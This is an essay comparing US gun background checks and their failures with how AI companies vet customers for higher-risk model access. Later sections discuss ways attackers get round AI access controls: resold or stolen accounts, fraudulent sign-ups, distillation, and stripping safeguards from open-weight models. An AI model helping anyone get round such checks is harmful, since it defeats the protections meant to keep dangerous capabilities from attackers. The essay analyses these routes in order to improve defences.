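California's 1991 ban on violent misdemeanants probably made its later buyers less risky. In *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime*, Shev, Wright and colleagues (2023) followed 78,878 people who bought handguns there in 2001, most of them until the end of 2013. Just under 17% had some criminal history. Those whose only previous arrests were for simple assault, the less serious kind, had four times the risk of arrest for one of the same four violent crimes (95% interval 2.8–5.9), and those with only theft arrests had 2.6 times the risk. Drunk driving, which doesn't normally stop anyone from buying a gun, is also a warning sign. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* found that buyers from the same group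 with alcohol-related convictions had two to three times the risk of a later arrest for violence.

These are large differences in risk, but a rule based on them would still miss many dangerous buyers. Here is roughly what happened to every 1,000 people in Shev's study:

| | Buyers | Later arrested for a serious violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Some criminal history | 170 | 17 |
| No criminal history | 830 | 23 |

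The bottom row uses the measured rate of 2.8%. The top row assumes 10%, because the rate ranged from 6.7% to 12.5% depending on the type of earlier crime. If California had refused everyone with a criminal history, it would have turned away 153 people who were not later arrested for serious violence, and would still have allowed sales to 23 of the 40 who were.

A narrower rule would refuse fewer harmless people, but even violent misdemeanours don't reliably predict later violence. In Washington state, about 30% of people with a violent misdemeanour charge faced another violent charge within five years, according to *Association of prior criminal charges and convictions*. A rule based on arrests would also bar some people who had done nothing wrong, and more of them in places with heavier policing.

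A criterion can also predict violence without refusals preventing it, because refused buyers may be just as violent without the gun. The Californian comparison of refused and approved buyers suggests that refusing people convicted of violent misdemeanors cuts their arrests for gun and violent crime by about a fifth. The studies here show that drunk drivers are riskier than other buyers, but not whether refusing them reduces violence.

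The evidence on mental health bans is weaker. Federal law bars people whom a court or similar authority has committed to an institution or formally judged to be dangerous or incompetent. In 2020, RAND found limited evidence that bans of this kind reduce violent crime. A psychiatric diagnosis alone doesn't disqualify anyone, so someone in a severe crisis who has never been through such a proceeding will pass the check.

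### The conviction the Air Force didn't report

On 5 November 2017, a gunman killed 26 people, including an unborn child, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. In 2012, while he was in the US Air Force, a military court had convicted him of assaulting his wife and his young stepson, whose skull he had fractured, and sentenced him to a year's confinement. The conviction made it illegal for him to buy a gun, as an equivalent civilian conviction would have.

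The Air Force was supposed to send the FBI his fingerprints and the outcome of the case, but it sent neither. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that the Air Force had missed four chances to submit the fingerprints and two to submit the outcome. After his conviction, he bought several guns from licensed dealers, including the rifle he used at the church. The dealers ran the checks, and the FBI found nothing that would stop the sales.

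This was a common failure. The inspector general examined convictions from 2015 and 2016 and found that the armed services had not sent about a quarter of the fingerprint cards and almost a third of the outcomes. A correct record would have stopped the sales at the shops, but it might not have stopped the attack, because Texas doesn't require checks on private sales.

Congress responded in 2018 with the Fix NICS Act, which requires federal agencies to certify twice a year that they are submitting their records. A Department of Justice report (2025) lists 46 agencies for the three periods from January 2022 to June 2023. The Defense Department, the source of the missing conviction record, didn't certify compliance in any of the three. It said it had made "sweeping progress" but couldn't completely rule out small discrepancies. For the first half of 2022, it reported submitting 17,118 records,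 more than the 16,772 it said it had created or held.

States have more of the relevant records, and federal law can't force states to share them. *NICS Reporting Procedures*, by Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites a 2020 survey in which only 23 states said that at least 80% of their felony charges had a final outcome on file. Without the outcome, FBI staff can see that police arrested someone but can't tell whether a court convicted them.

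Bad records also block the wrong people. In 2023, buyers challenged 22,615 denials, and the FBI had overturned 28% of them by the end of the year, according to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). The most common reason was that fingerprints showed the buyer wasn't the person in the record.

### The check that ran out of time

In the Charleston, South Carolina, case, a relevant record existed but the FBI examiner couldn't find it in time. In April 2015, a 21-year-old man tried to buy a pistol from a dealer near Columbia. Police had arrested him on a drug charge a few weeks earlier. The charge alone didn't disqualify him, but the police report said he had admitted possessing the drug. The FBI later said the admission would have been enough to deny the sale, because federal law bars unlawful drug users from possessing guns.

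The examiner never saw that report. The arrest record wrongly named the county sheriff's office as the arresting agency instead of the Columbia city police. The sheriff's office referred her to the city police, but they weren't on her contact list for that county, so she tried the police in neighbouring West Columbia, who had no record of the case. After three business days without an answer, the dealer could legally hand over the pistol, and did. The buyer used it two months later to murder nine people at a Bible study in a historic Black church, according to the Center for American Progress' *Charleston Loophole FAQ* (2021).

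Gun-control groups call the three-day rule the "Charleston loophole". *Why Anti-Gunners in Congress Want to Close a Non-Existent Loophole*, an article in the National Rifle Association's magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, argues that a longer deadline wouldn't have prevented the shooting. That is plausible if the deadline were only a few days longer, since the examiner was asking the wrong police force. But a rule against selling until the check is finished would have stopped this sale, at least while the check remained open. Colorado, Oregon, Utah and Washington have such a rule.

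The magazine also argues that without the deadline, the FBI would have no incentive to finish checks on time. The deadline doesn't seem to be a very strong incentive, because the FBI never finishes most of the checks that miss it. From 2015 to 2019, an average of 284,386 checks a year ran past three business days, according to Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole*, which draws on FBI reports. The FBI deleted about 208,000 of them each year, still unresolved, after 90 days.

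The gun industry's figure is much lower. According to NSSF's *Fast Facts* (2021), only 0.7% of the checks delayed in 2019 were never resolved, which would be several thousand. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing. NBC News' later report, *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time*, supports the higher one. It found that about a million checks, or 4.2%, ran past three business days in 2020 and 2021, and that the FBI completed only about a quarter of them.

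These are the cases that the FBI passed to ATF after a late check because a prohibited buyer might already have had the gun, or in the middle row, those in which the buyer got one:

| Period | Cases per year |
|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 4,059 |
| 2020–2021 | 5,782 |
| 2023 | 3,139 |

In 2023, ATF sent 2,128 retrieval cases to its field offices, including some from state agencies. This is an encouraging fall from 2021, but the figures leave out every check that the FBI deleted before finishing. Between 2015 and 2019, about 5.3% of the checks that the FBI finished late involved a sale to a prohibited person. At the same rate, the deleted checks would add about 11,000 cases a year. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the deleted checks may differ from the finished ones.

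Even a well-chosen criterion can delay an instant check if the records don't contain the facts needed to apply it. A conviction for misdemeanour domestic violence disqualifies a buyer only if the victim was the buyer's spouse or had another qualifying relationship with the buyer, and the court file may say only "assault". Everytown cites a government finding that 30% of denials on this ground between 2006 and 2015 took the FBI more than three business days.

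### Vetting without a list of attackers

AI companies ask for positive proof of legitimate work because they have no equivalent of the FBI's databases. Access to criminal records wouldn't help them much. Courts have convicted few people of trying to make a biological weapon, and many cybercriminals have never been caught or even identified, so a records search would clear almost every would-be attacker.

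Companies also don't know which evidence best predicts good behaviour. Wintemute, Shev and their colleagues could link gun buyers to years of arrest records and calculate how strongly each type of conviction predicted later arrests. An AI company could begin similar research by keeping the evidence each applicant submitted and comparing it with later bans for misuse. It might find, for example, that customers who qualified with a client reference were banned more often than those who qualified with an accreditation.

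When a review runs late, a gun dealer can usually complete the sale, while an applicant for AI access goes without it, which is the better default. But staff with a long queue and a two-day target, such as the one Anthropic has for its lowest cyber tier, may be tempted to approve doubtful cases, which would have much the same result as a default sale.

Missing records could still be a problem. OpenAI requires institutions with biology access to report suspected misuse, but this works only if someone at the institution notices the misuse and reports it. The Air Force was legally required to report convictions but failed to for years. An AI company that relies on its customers to report should test whether they do, for example by checking its usage logs each year for unreported misuse at a random sample of institutions.

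### One malicious applicant in 10,000

Even an accurate review will mostly reject honest people if malicious applicants are rare. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and that the review catches 90% of malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. With a million applicants, which is unrealistic but keeps the numbers whole, the results are:

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
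|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Rejected | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Approved | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 rejected applicants (0.18%) are malicious. Rejection is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and it would be wrong to treat rejected applicants as suspects or to share their names with other companies as a warning.

Gun criteria do better on this measure because violence is more common among the people they cover. In the Californian example, about 10% of buyers with a criminal history were later arrested for a serious violent crime. The base rate, meaning how common the problem is before any check, matters as much as the quality of the check. If one AI applicant in 100 were malicious, the same review would reject 9,000 malicious applicants and 49,500 honest ones, so about 15% of those rejected would be malicious.

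Cutting wrongful rejections from 5% to 0.5% would spare about 45,000 honest applicants, a real benefit to defenders and researchers, but the same 10 attackers would get in. Raising the share of attackers caught from 90% to 99% would cut the number approved from 10 to 1 and barely change the number of honest people rejected.

Allowing appeals would help honest applicants but also let more malicious ones through. Suppose everyone rejected gets a second, independent review that is equally accurate. The number of honest people rejected falls from 49,995 to about 2,500, but 9 of the 90 rejected malicious applicants now pass, which raises the number of malicious applicants approved from 10 to 19. Appeals may well be worth that added risk in cyber, where a typical attacker can probably find another tool. In biology, where a single attacker could do far more damage, a company might reasonably require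 new evidence before it reconsiders.

The 90% is also the number a company is least likely to know. It can estimate wrongful rejections by closely reviewing a random sample, but it can't count the attackers it approved, because they fooled it. It could hire people to apply with invented companies and borrowed credentials, and see how many get through.

The estimate would also need regular updating, because attackers adapt. A catch rate of 90% is an average across attackers. A clumsy one might almost always fail, while a well-funded group that has studied the requirements might almost always pass, so the 10 in 100 who get in could easily be the 10 most capable.

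### The scientist with every credential

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. He had a security clearance and authorised access to anthrax, and he had helped the FBI analyse material from the letters.

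Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory, and some of his colleagues never accepted its conclusion.

If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any review based on credentials. He had a doctorate, a respected employer and a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions about anthrax. A programme that approves institutions for a purpose would have had no obvious reason to reject his employer.

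Missing information may have played a part here too. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records after his death and concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The Army could have obtained files containing much of that history. The panel did its review after the FBI had named him as the killer, which makes warning signs easier to see, but its finding suggests that the clearance process was weaker than it appeared.

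Since 27 November 2026, licensed gun dealers have been able to run the federal background check on employees who handle guns, according to *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks* (Parsons, 2026). The check is optional and searches for the same kinds of record as a check on a buyer. It could catch an employee with a felony conviction, but, like a similar check in an approved laboratory, it would miss a trusted employee with a clean record who abuses that trust.

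Credential checks still keep out unskilled attackers, as they do in cybersecurity, and an anthrax specialist with his own laboratory wouldn't need much help from a model. The insider who gains most from an access tier may be someone in between, such as a scientist with genuine credentials who has never worked with the pathogen they are asking about. A company could look for such users by comparing approved users' requests with the research their institutions described when applying for access.

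## Private sales, straw purchases and theft

An estimated 287,400 people in US prisons in 2016 had a gun with them when they committed their crime. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, found that only 7% of them had bought it in their own name from a licensed dealer. Their figures come from a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, which interviewed a national sample of prisoners face to face:

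| Where the prisoner got the gun | Share |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43% |
| Family member, friend or gift | 25% |
| Licensed dealer, in the prisoner's own name | 7% |
| Found at the scene of the crime | 7% |
| Stolen by the prisoner | 6% |
| Everything else | About 12% |

Only 0.8% got the gun at a gun show.

The table shows only the last transfer of each gun. A prisoner who bought a pistol from a drug dealer may not know that it had been stolen, or that someone with a clean record had bought it from a shop to resell. If a friend bought the gun for the prisoner, Alper and Glaze count it under family and friends, although it may have been a straw purchase. Theft and straw purchases therefore probably matter more than the table suggests.

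Only about a fifth of these prisoners got the gun to use in that crime. Many of the others could have given a seller an honest, harmless-sounding reason for wanting one.

### From the shop to the street

When police recover a gun, ATF can often trace it to the first person who bought it from a dealer. According to a 2002 ATF report cited in *The mitigating effect of low firearm background check requirements on firearm homicides* (Ashworth and Kozinetz, 2021), 85% of crime guns were found with someone other than that buyer.

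Straw purchases explain part of this. They are the second most common source of crime guns, according to Charbonneau and colleagues, who cite ATF's study of its own trafficking investigations. About two-thirds of the guns in those investigations were new, according to Everytown's *Appendix 3* (2025), so traffickers seem to get many of their guns from shops, by straw purchase or theft. This is compatible with what prisoners said, because guns that straw buyers resell can reach the street market.

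Permit laws may make straw buyers harder to find. According to Ashworth and Kozinetz, some people in the Baltimore survey mentioned earlier said guns had become harder to get after Maryland's 2013 law. Their reasons were that prices had gone up, there were fewer sellers they trusted, and people were less willing to buy a gun for them.

Between 2018 and 2023, police recovered an average of about 340,000 guns a year that ATF could trace to a dealer's sale, while annual sales were about 15 million. Everytown calculates that police recovered about 25% of the traced guns within a year of the sale and about half within three years. Everytown treats every gun recovered within three years as probably trafficked.

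That is too broad, because some people commit crimes with guns they bought for themselves, and thieves also steal new guns. But the trace data also omit many trafficked guns, because only 55% of police agencies trace the crime guns they recover. The other half of the traced guns had been in circulation for more than three years, and some may have passed through several honest owners. More careful vetting of the first buyer would have done little about those.

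### How many guns change hands without a check

Charbonneau and colleagues estimate that 28–43% of guns were acquired outside licensed dealers, with or without a background check. The estimate comes from the 2019 National Firearms Survey, which questioned 2,950 gun owners.

*Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (2017) gives a better-known estimate, based on a 2015 online survey of 1,613 gun owners. Among those who had got their latest gun in the previous two years, 22% (95% confidence interval 16–27%) had done so without a background check. The researchers also counted showing a gun licence or permit as a check. The comparable figure from 1994 was 40%, so checks appear to have become much more common.

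Both surveys found a large difference between states that require checks on private sales and states that don't. These are the shares of guns that owners got without a check, with 95% intervals:

| | States that require checks | States that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Private purchases in the previous two years (2015 survey) | 26% (5–47) | 57% (40–75) |
| Purchases from a friend, relative or acquaintance (2019 survey) | 40% (23–60) | 74% (58–85) |
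| Latest gun, from any source (2019 survey) | 12% (9–16) | 24% (21–28) |

Charbonneau and colleagues write that 22% of owners in the 2019 survey skipped the check even where the law required one, but the survey's figure for those states is 12%.

The bottom row allows a more realistic version of the earlier calculation about 1,000 people who would use a gun to hurt someone. If a new law raised the share who face a check from 76% to 88% and the other shares stayed the same, the number stopped would rise from 73 to 84. This assumes dangerous buyers are as likely as other owners to go through a check, which is probably too optimistic.

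The surveys may also make the laws look more effective than they are. An owner who skipped a check in a state that requires one would have to admit to taking part in an illegal sale, while an owner in a state without the requirement would not. And people who know they would fail a check may be less likely to report owning a gun.

### A gap in the law or a broken law

If someone in Texas sells a neighbour a pistol for cash without a background check, they probably haven't broken any law, but in Washington state they probably have. To stop such sales, Texas would need a new law, while Washington would need people to obey its existing one.

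The 2019 survey gives a rough idea of how much each problem matters. In states that didn't require a check, 74% of people who bought from a friend, relative or acquaintance did so without one. In states that did, the figure was 40%. If the law explains the difference, requiring checks eliminates a little under half of these unchecked sales. Some of the remaining sales may be legal, since state laws often exempt transfers between close relatives, but many are probably not.

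*Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) cites a finding that 95% of prohibited people who got guns for criminal purposes used sellers who didn't have to run background checks. This is weaker support for requiring those checks than it seems, because the sellers might be hobbyists or drug dealers. Hobbyists might run checks if a new law required them, but drug dealers would be unlikely to.

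If people obey a new law, the number of background checks should go up. In Delaware it rose by 22–34%, depending on the type of gun, after the state's 2013 law. An early study found no overall change in Colorado or Washington. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues then followed Washington until the end of 2018 and added Oregon. They compared each state's handgun checks with those of a synthetic control:

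| | Checks per 100,000 people a month | Expected without the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 349.9 | 297.1 | 18% |
| Washington | 237.7 | 228.6 | 4% |

Oregon's increase fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.074). Washington's could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

These results point to weak compliance in Washington, but the total number of checks isn't a very sensitive measure of it. Private sales made up only 1.3% of the state's handgun checks in the law's first year and 4.8% in the last year of the study, and an increase that small would be hard to see in the total. But national surveys suggest that private sales are a much larger share of the market than 4.8%, so many sellers in Washington were probably still skipping the check.

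Some gun owners openly refused to obey. When Washington's law took effect, opponents held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital, according to Degli Esposti and colleagues. Others may not have known about the law. Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, used the 2019 survey to see whether gun owners knew if their state required checks on private sales:

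| Does your state require a check? | Owners in states that do | Owners in states that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 45% |
| No | 11% | 24% |
| Unsure | 29% | 31% |

Many of the 60% who gave the right answer in states with the law may have been guessing, since 45% of owners in states without such a law believed they had one.

In a 2016 national survey described by The Journalist's Resource, only 46% of 238 private gun sellers thought they were responsible for checking that the buyer was eligible to buy a gun.

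A publicity campaign could inform sellers who don't know the law, and making checks cheap and convenient could persuade those who find them a nuisance. Neither would have much effect on someone at the rally or someone who sells guns to criminals for a living.

Time alone doesn't solve the problem either. California has required background checks on private sales since 1991, but in a 2018 survey, 17% of owners who had bought their most recent gun in California since then said they hadn't gone through one.

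### Guns from the state next door

Guns can also come into a strict state from a less strict neighbour. Federal law exempts private sales from checks only when the buyer and seller live in the same state, so someone who crosses a state line to avoid a check usually breaks the law. Avoiding a check this way is still easier when the neighbouring state doesn't require checks on private sales, because sellers there can sell to local buyers without a dealer and may not look closely at where a buyer lives.

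Most out-of-state crime guns come from nearby or bordering states, according to ATF figures that Ashworth and Kozinetz cite. One study they describe estimated that permit laws raise the number of crime guns from other states by 33.5%. Another found that permit laws cut the number of crime guns first sold within the state by 3.9%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show whether the total number of crime guns went up or down.

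If guns from less strict states undermine strict laws, places close to those states should have more gun homicides. Ashworth and Kozinetz tested this in 148 large counties in states that required checks or permits for at least some private sales. They measured the driving distance from the centre of each county to the nearest state without such a law. After they adjusted for poverty, race and other violent crime, each extra ten miles was associated with about a 1% lower gun homicide rate.

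This result is weak. It was no longer statistically significant within the states that regulated all gun sales (p = 0.62) or within those that regulated only handguns (p = 0.11). Counties in the handgun-only states were on average about 74 miles from a less strict state and had 5.4 gun homicides per 100,000 people. Those in states that regulated all guns were on average about 149 miles away and had 3.6. The overall association could therefore partly reflect other differences between the two groups of states. Ashworth and Kozinetz suggest that each group may have had too few counties to detect an effect.

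Some other evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of state lines. A 2022 study of 3,107 counties found that gun shows cluster in counties next to states with universal background checks, according to The Journalist's Resource. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of trafficking. But a gun show's location doesn't establish where its customers live, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

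### What the companies forbid

Each way around a gun check has a rough equivalent in AI access:

| Guns | AI access | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Private sale where no check is required | Using a company that doesn't verify its customers | No |
| Private sale without a required check | An approved firm letting its clients use the model without permission | Yes |
| Straw purchase | A customer getting approved in order to pass on access | Yes |
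| Theft | Using a stolen login | Yes |
| Buying under a false name | Opening a fraudulent account | Yes |

The first row shows a gap that a company can't close alone. A criminal looking for a less strict state has to drive there, whereas switching to a less strict AI company may take only a few minutes. Distance may protect some places from a neighbour's weak gun laws, but AI companies can't expect the same protection. They would need to agree on minimum checks, or a government would have to require them. Neither approach would cover models that anyone can download.

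The other rows involve breaking existing rules. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from selling or sharing their access, or relaying outsiders' requests to the model. They also can't build the model into a product for their own customers, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for firms that want to do this.

Besides managed services, Anthropic now accepts applications for defensive products that use the model in the background, as long as the customer can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its access.

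Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. In the top two tiers, an organisation may add only people from the team it named in its application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it. Software can count accounts, but it can't detect whether the person using one is on the approved team, or whether an employee is typing in questions for a friend.

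Neither company's programme page gives the number of customers who break these rules. Approved customers are probably more likely to obey than private gun sellers, because their activity leaves records and they may depend on the model for their work. But the gun surveys are a reason to measure compliance instead of assuming it, since many private sales went unchecked despite a clear legal requirement.

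Honest customers may also misunderstand the rules. Anthropic's rules count a researcher's independent hunt for flaws through a company's bug bounty programme as internal work, but the same job done for a client counts as external work and needs a second approval. On the Team plan, some people with access may never have read the terms. An AI company can at least show users the rule when they send a request, which a state government can't do for the buyer and seller in a private gun sale.

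### Resold and stolen accounts

A single leaked account could undo much of the vetting. In the earlier example, a review rejected 90 of 100 malicious applicants and mistakenly approved 10. If one approved customer then resells access to 45 of the rejected applicants, the number of attackers with access rises from 10 to 55. A straw buyer would have to supply 45 guns to arm that many people, but all 45 applicants could send requests through the same account.

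Sharing on that scale should also be easier to notice, because the account would be unusually busy or switch between unrelated targets. A reseller who serves one or two careful customers would be much harder to spot. Limiting each user's activity would reduce the value of a resold account, but it would also hinder security teams with large systems to check.

People do resell access to AI models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly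 all the attacks it had seen.

The report suggests that some attackers will pay for a commercial model even though free ones exist. If so, approved accounts with fewer refusals would presumably be worth more to them, and AI companies should expect people to try to buy these accounts. The report doesn't establish that access tiers are leaking, because someone can resell an ordinary account as well as an approved one.

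A 2026 study of gun theft, summarised in the Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *A half dozen new HICRC journal articles have already been published* (2026), found that owners were more likely to have a gun stolen if they carried guns, kept one in the car, or stored guns loaded and unlocked. Logins to an AI system can also be stolen, and an organisation with many approved users gives thieves more of them to steal. This is a reason to approve only the people who need access, as well as to protect their logins.

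A gun owner will eventually notice that a stolen gun is missing, but someone whose login has been stolen can often keep using it and may not realise that anyone else has it. The AI company can cancel the login within seconds of learning about the theft, so the harm depends heavily on how quickly someone notices it.

### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that bans distillation can close the accounts it catches, which gives distillers a reason to open more accounts under false names or use other people's.

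People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

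Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Better identity verification could make fraudulent accounts harder to open, but it wouldn't stop a customer who uses their real identity from breaking those terms. A company may also need to look at what an account asks for, and how much.

The gun trade has no close equivalent to distillation, because a trafficker with one pistol can't use it to make a thousand more. The buyer of a resold account loses access when the account is closed, but someone using an account for distillation keeps the answers already collected. If those answers include help with exploits or virology, the new model may learn some of the same skills, and the new model's developer decides who can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore probably watch for distillation most closely among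 customers with reduced refusals, even though those customers have passed the strictest checks.

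## Home-made guns and downloadable models

Someone who can't buy, borrow or steal a gun can still make one. A privately made firearm is one assembled from a kit, printed or otherwise made outside a licensed factory. Many have no serial number, and people often call those "ghost guns" because police can't trace them to a buyer. Open-weight models similarly let people avoid an AI company's checks.

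### Who owns home-made guns

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) reports the first nationally representative survey of these guns. In December 2024, Ipsos invited 21,907 members of its panel of US adults to take the survey online, and 12,909 (59%) did. Of these, 4,059 owned a working gun, including 138 who had at least one that was privately made. Extrapolated nationally, about 2.9 million adults (95% interval 2.2–3.8 million) own about 10.1 million privately made firearms.

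| How the gun was made | Guns (millions) |
|---|---|
| Assembled from a kit | 3.4 |
| Built from an unfinished frame or receiver | 3.2 |
| 3D-printed | 1.6 |
| Machined from raw materials | 1.1 |
| Other | 0.7 |

The frame or receiver holds the firing mechanism, and the law treats it as a gun in its own right. About 4.7 million of the guns were handguns and 5.4 million were long guns, such as rifles.

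The total of 10.1 million is uncertain. It excludes one respondent who reported owning 100 of these guns, and including that person would raise it to 12.8 million. Owners had 3.5 each on average, but the interval for that average runs from 1.8 to 5.2, which alone would put the total anywhere from about 5 to 15 million.

The total also includes guns that aren't ghost guns. The question covered guns "put together from parts", so someone who bought a receiver with a serial number from a dealer and added a barrel might have said yes. The guns without serial numbers, about half the total or 4.9 million, are a better estimate of the number that police couldn't trace.

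Most owners of home-made guns seem to be enthusiasts. About 55% had six or more guns of all kinds, compared with 24% of other gun owners, and only 11% had just one. But people barred from owning guns have good reason not to report a home-made pistol in a survey, so the survey probably misses many of the owners who matter most for crime.

Police recovered 27,490 privately made firearms at crime scenes in 2023, up from 1,629 in 2017. The 2023 figure is about one for every 370 privately made firearms that Americans own. Police also recover about 340,000 guns a year that ATF can trace to a dealer's sale, so privately made firearms are at most about 7% of the two groups combined. They are probably under 3% of the guns Americans own, if the Small Arms Survey's 2017 estimate of 393 million civilian guns is roughly right. Privately made firearms therefore seem to be overrepresented among guns recovered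 from crimes, perhaps partly because they are newer than most guns.

### The federal rule on kits

Until 2022, a company could sell a kit containing an almost finished pistol frame, the other parts and the tools to complete it. ATF generally didn't treat the unfinished frame as a gun, so the seller didn't have to give it a serial number or run a background check on the buyer.

An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 changed this by treating kits and unfinished frames as guns if a buyer could readily turn them into a working gun. Their makers had to add serial numbers, and their sellers had to run background checks. Licensed dealers also had to put serial numbers on any privately made firearms they took in. The rule did not cover people who print a gun or machine one from raw metal for their own use.

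Kit makers and gun owners sued, arguing that a box of parts isn't a gun. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on the wording of the Gun Control Act, which covers weapons that someone can "readily" convert to fire. It discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which someone who had never seen it before turned into a pistol in 21 minutes using common tools and online videos.

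The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so they lost once the Court found that it lawfully covered at least some kits. The Court didn't decide how unfinished a product must be to no longer count as a gun, so a company could still argue in a later case that its product falls outside the law.

### What happened after the rule

Recoveries kept rising, from more than 19,000 in 2021, according to Gorsuch's opinion, to 27,490 in 2023, the first full year under the rule. That is an increase of about 45%. Growth slowed from roughly 85% a year between 2017 and 2021 to about 20% a year over the next two years, but growth from a very small base usually slows even without a new rule.

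It is also too early to judge the rule by its first full year. People could keep using kits they had bought before August 2022, and many guns circulate for years before police recover them. The rule's legal status was uncertain for part of 2023 because a federal judge in Texas struck it down before the Supreme Court put it back in force during the appeal.

Some of the survey's results are encouraging. Among owners who got their latest privately made firearm in the two years before the survey, 67% said they went through a background check, compared with 45% of those who got theirs earlier. The recent group's firearms were also more likely to have serial numbers (69% against 54%), though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The recent group had only 40 people, and Fletcher and colleagues say their sample was too small to test the rule directly.

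About two-thirds of the privately made firearms in the survey started as a kit or an unfinished part, which the owner had usually bought from a company. A rule on sellers can cover those guns, but it can't do much about the quarter or so that owners printed or machined themselves. That share could grow as printers get cheaper.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

An AI company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, pass on copies and run it where nobody is watching. Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas each additional gun takes more parts and work.

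The AI market still has something like a kit seller, which is the company that hosts open-weight models. The most capable of these models are far too big for a home computer (Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters), so many people pay a hosting company to run them. A government could require hosting companies to check their customers. Like the kit rule, this would cover the convenient route but miss people willing to do more of the work themselves, in this case by renting computers and running the model privately.

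An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses some capability but also saves money. AISI paid about $85 for one long run of a simulated cyberattack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

### How far behind they are in cyber

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model (one that its developer keeps on its own servers) first reached it. Here are three recent estimates for cyber:

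| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6–7 |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap was 6 to 10 months in AISI's earlier tests, which covered models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have narrowed.

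The gap can be larger on the hardest tasks. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and it never used one to gain full control of the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success.

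Estimates of general ability put open-weight models closer. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. Epoch AI puts the average general gap since January 2026 at four months. These figures may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

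Four to seven months seems a reasonable working estimate for cyber at the end of 2026. It is based mostly on models released between June and August, and a single new release could change it.

### How far behind they are in biology

There doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate in months for biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber result to anything else, and the other evidence is old or indirect.

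In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after testing how dangerous others could make it. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers retrained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April. This implies that gpt-oss was more than three and a half months behind closed models in biology, but the result covers only one model from more than a year ago.

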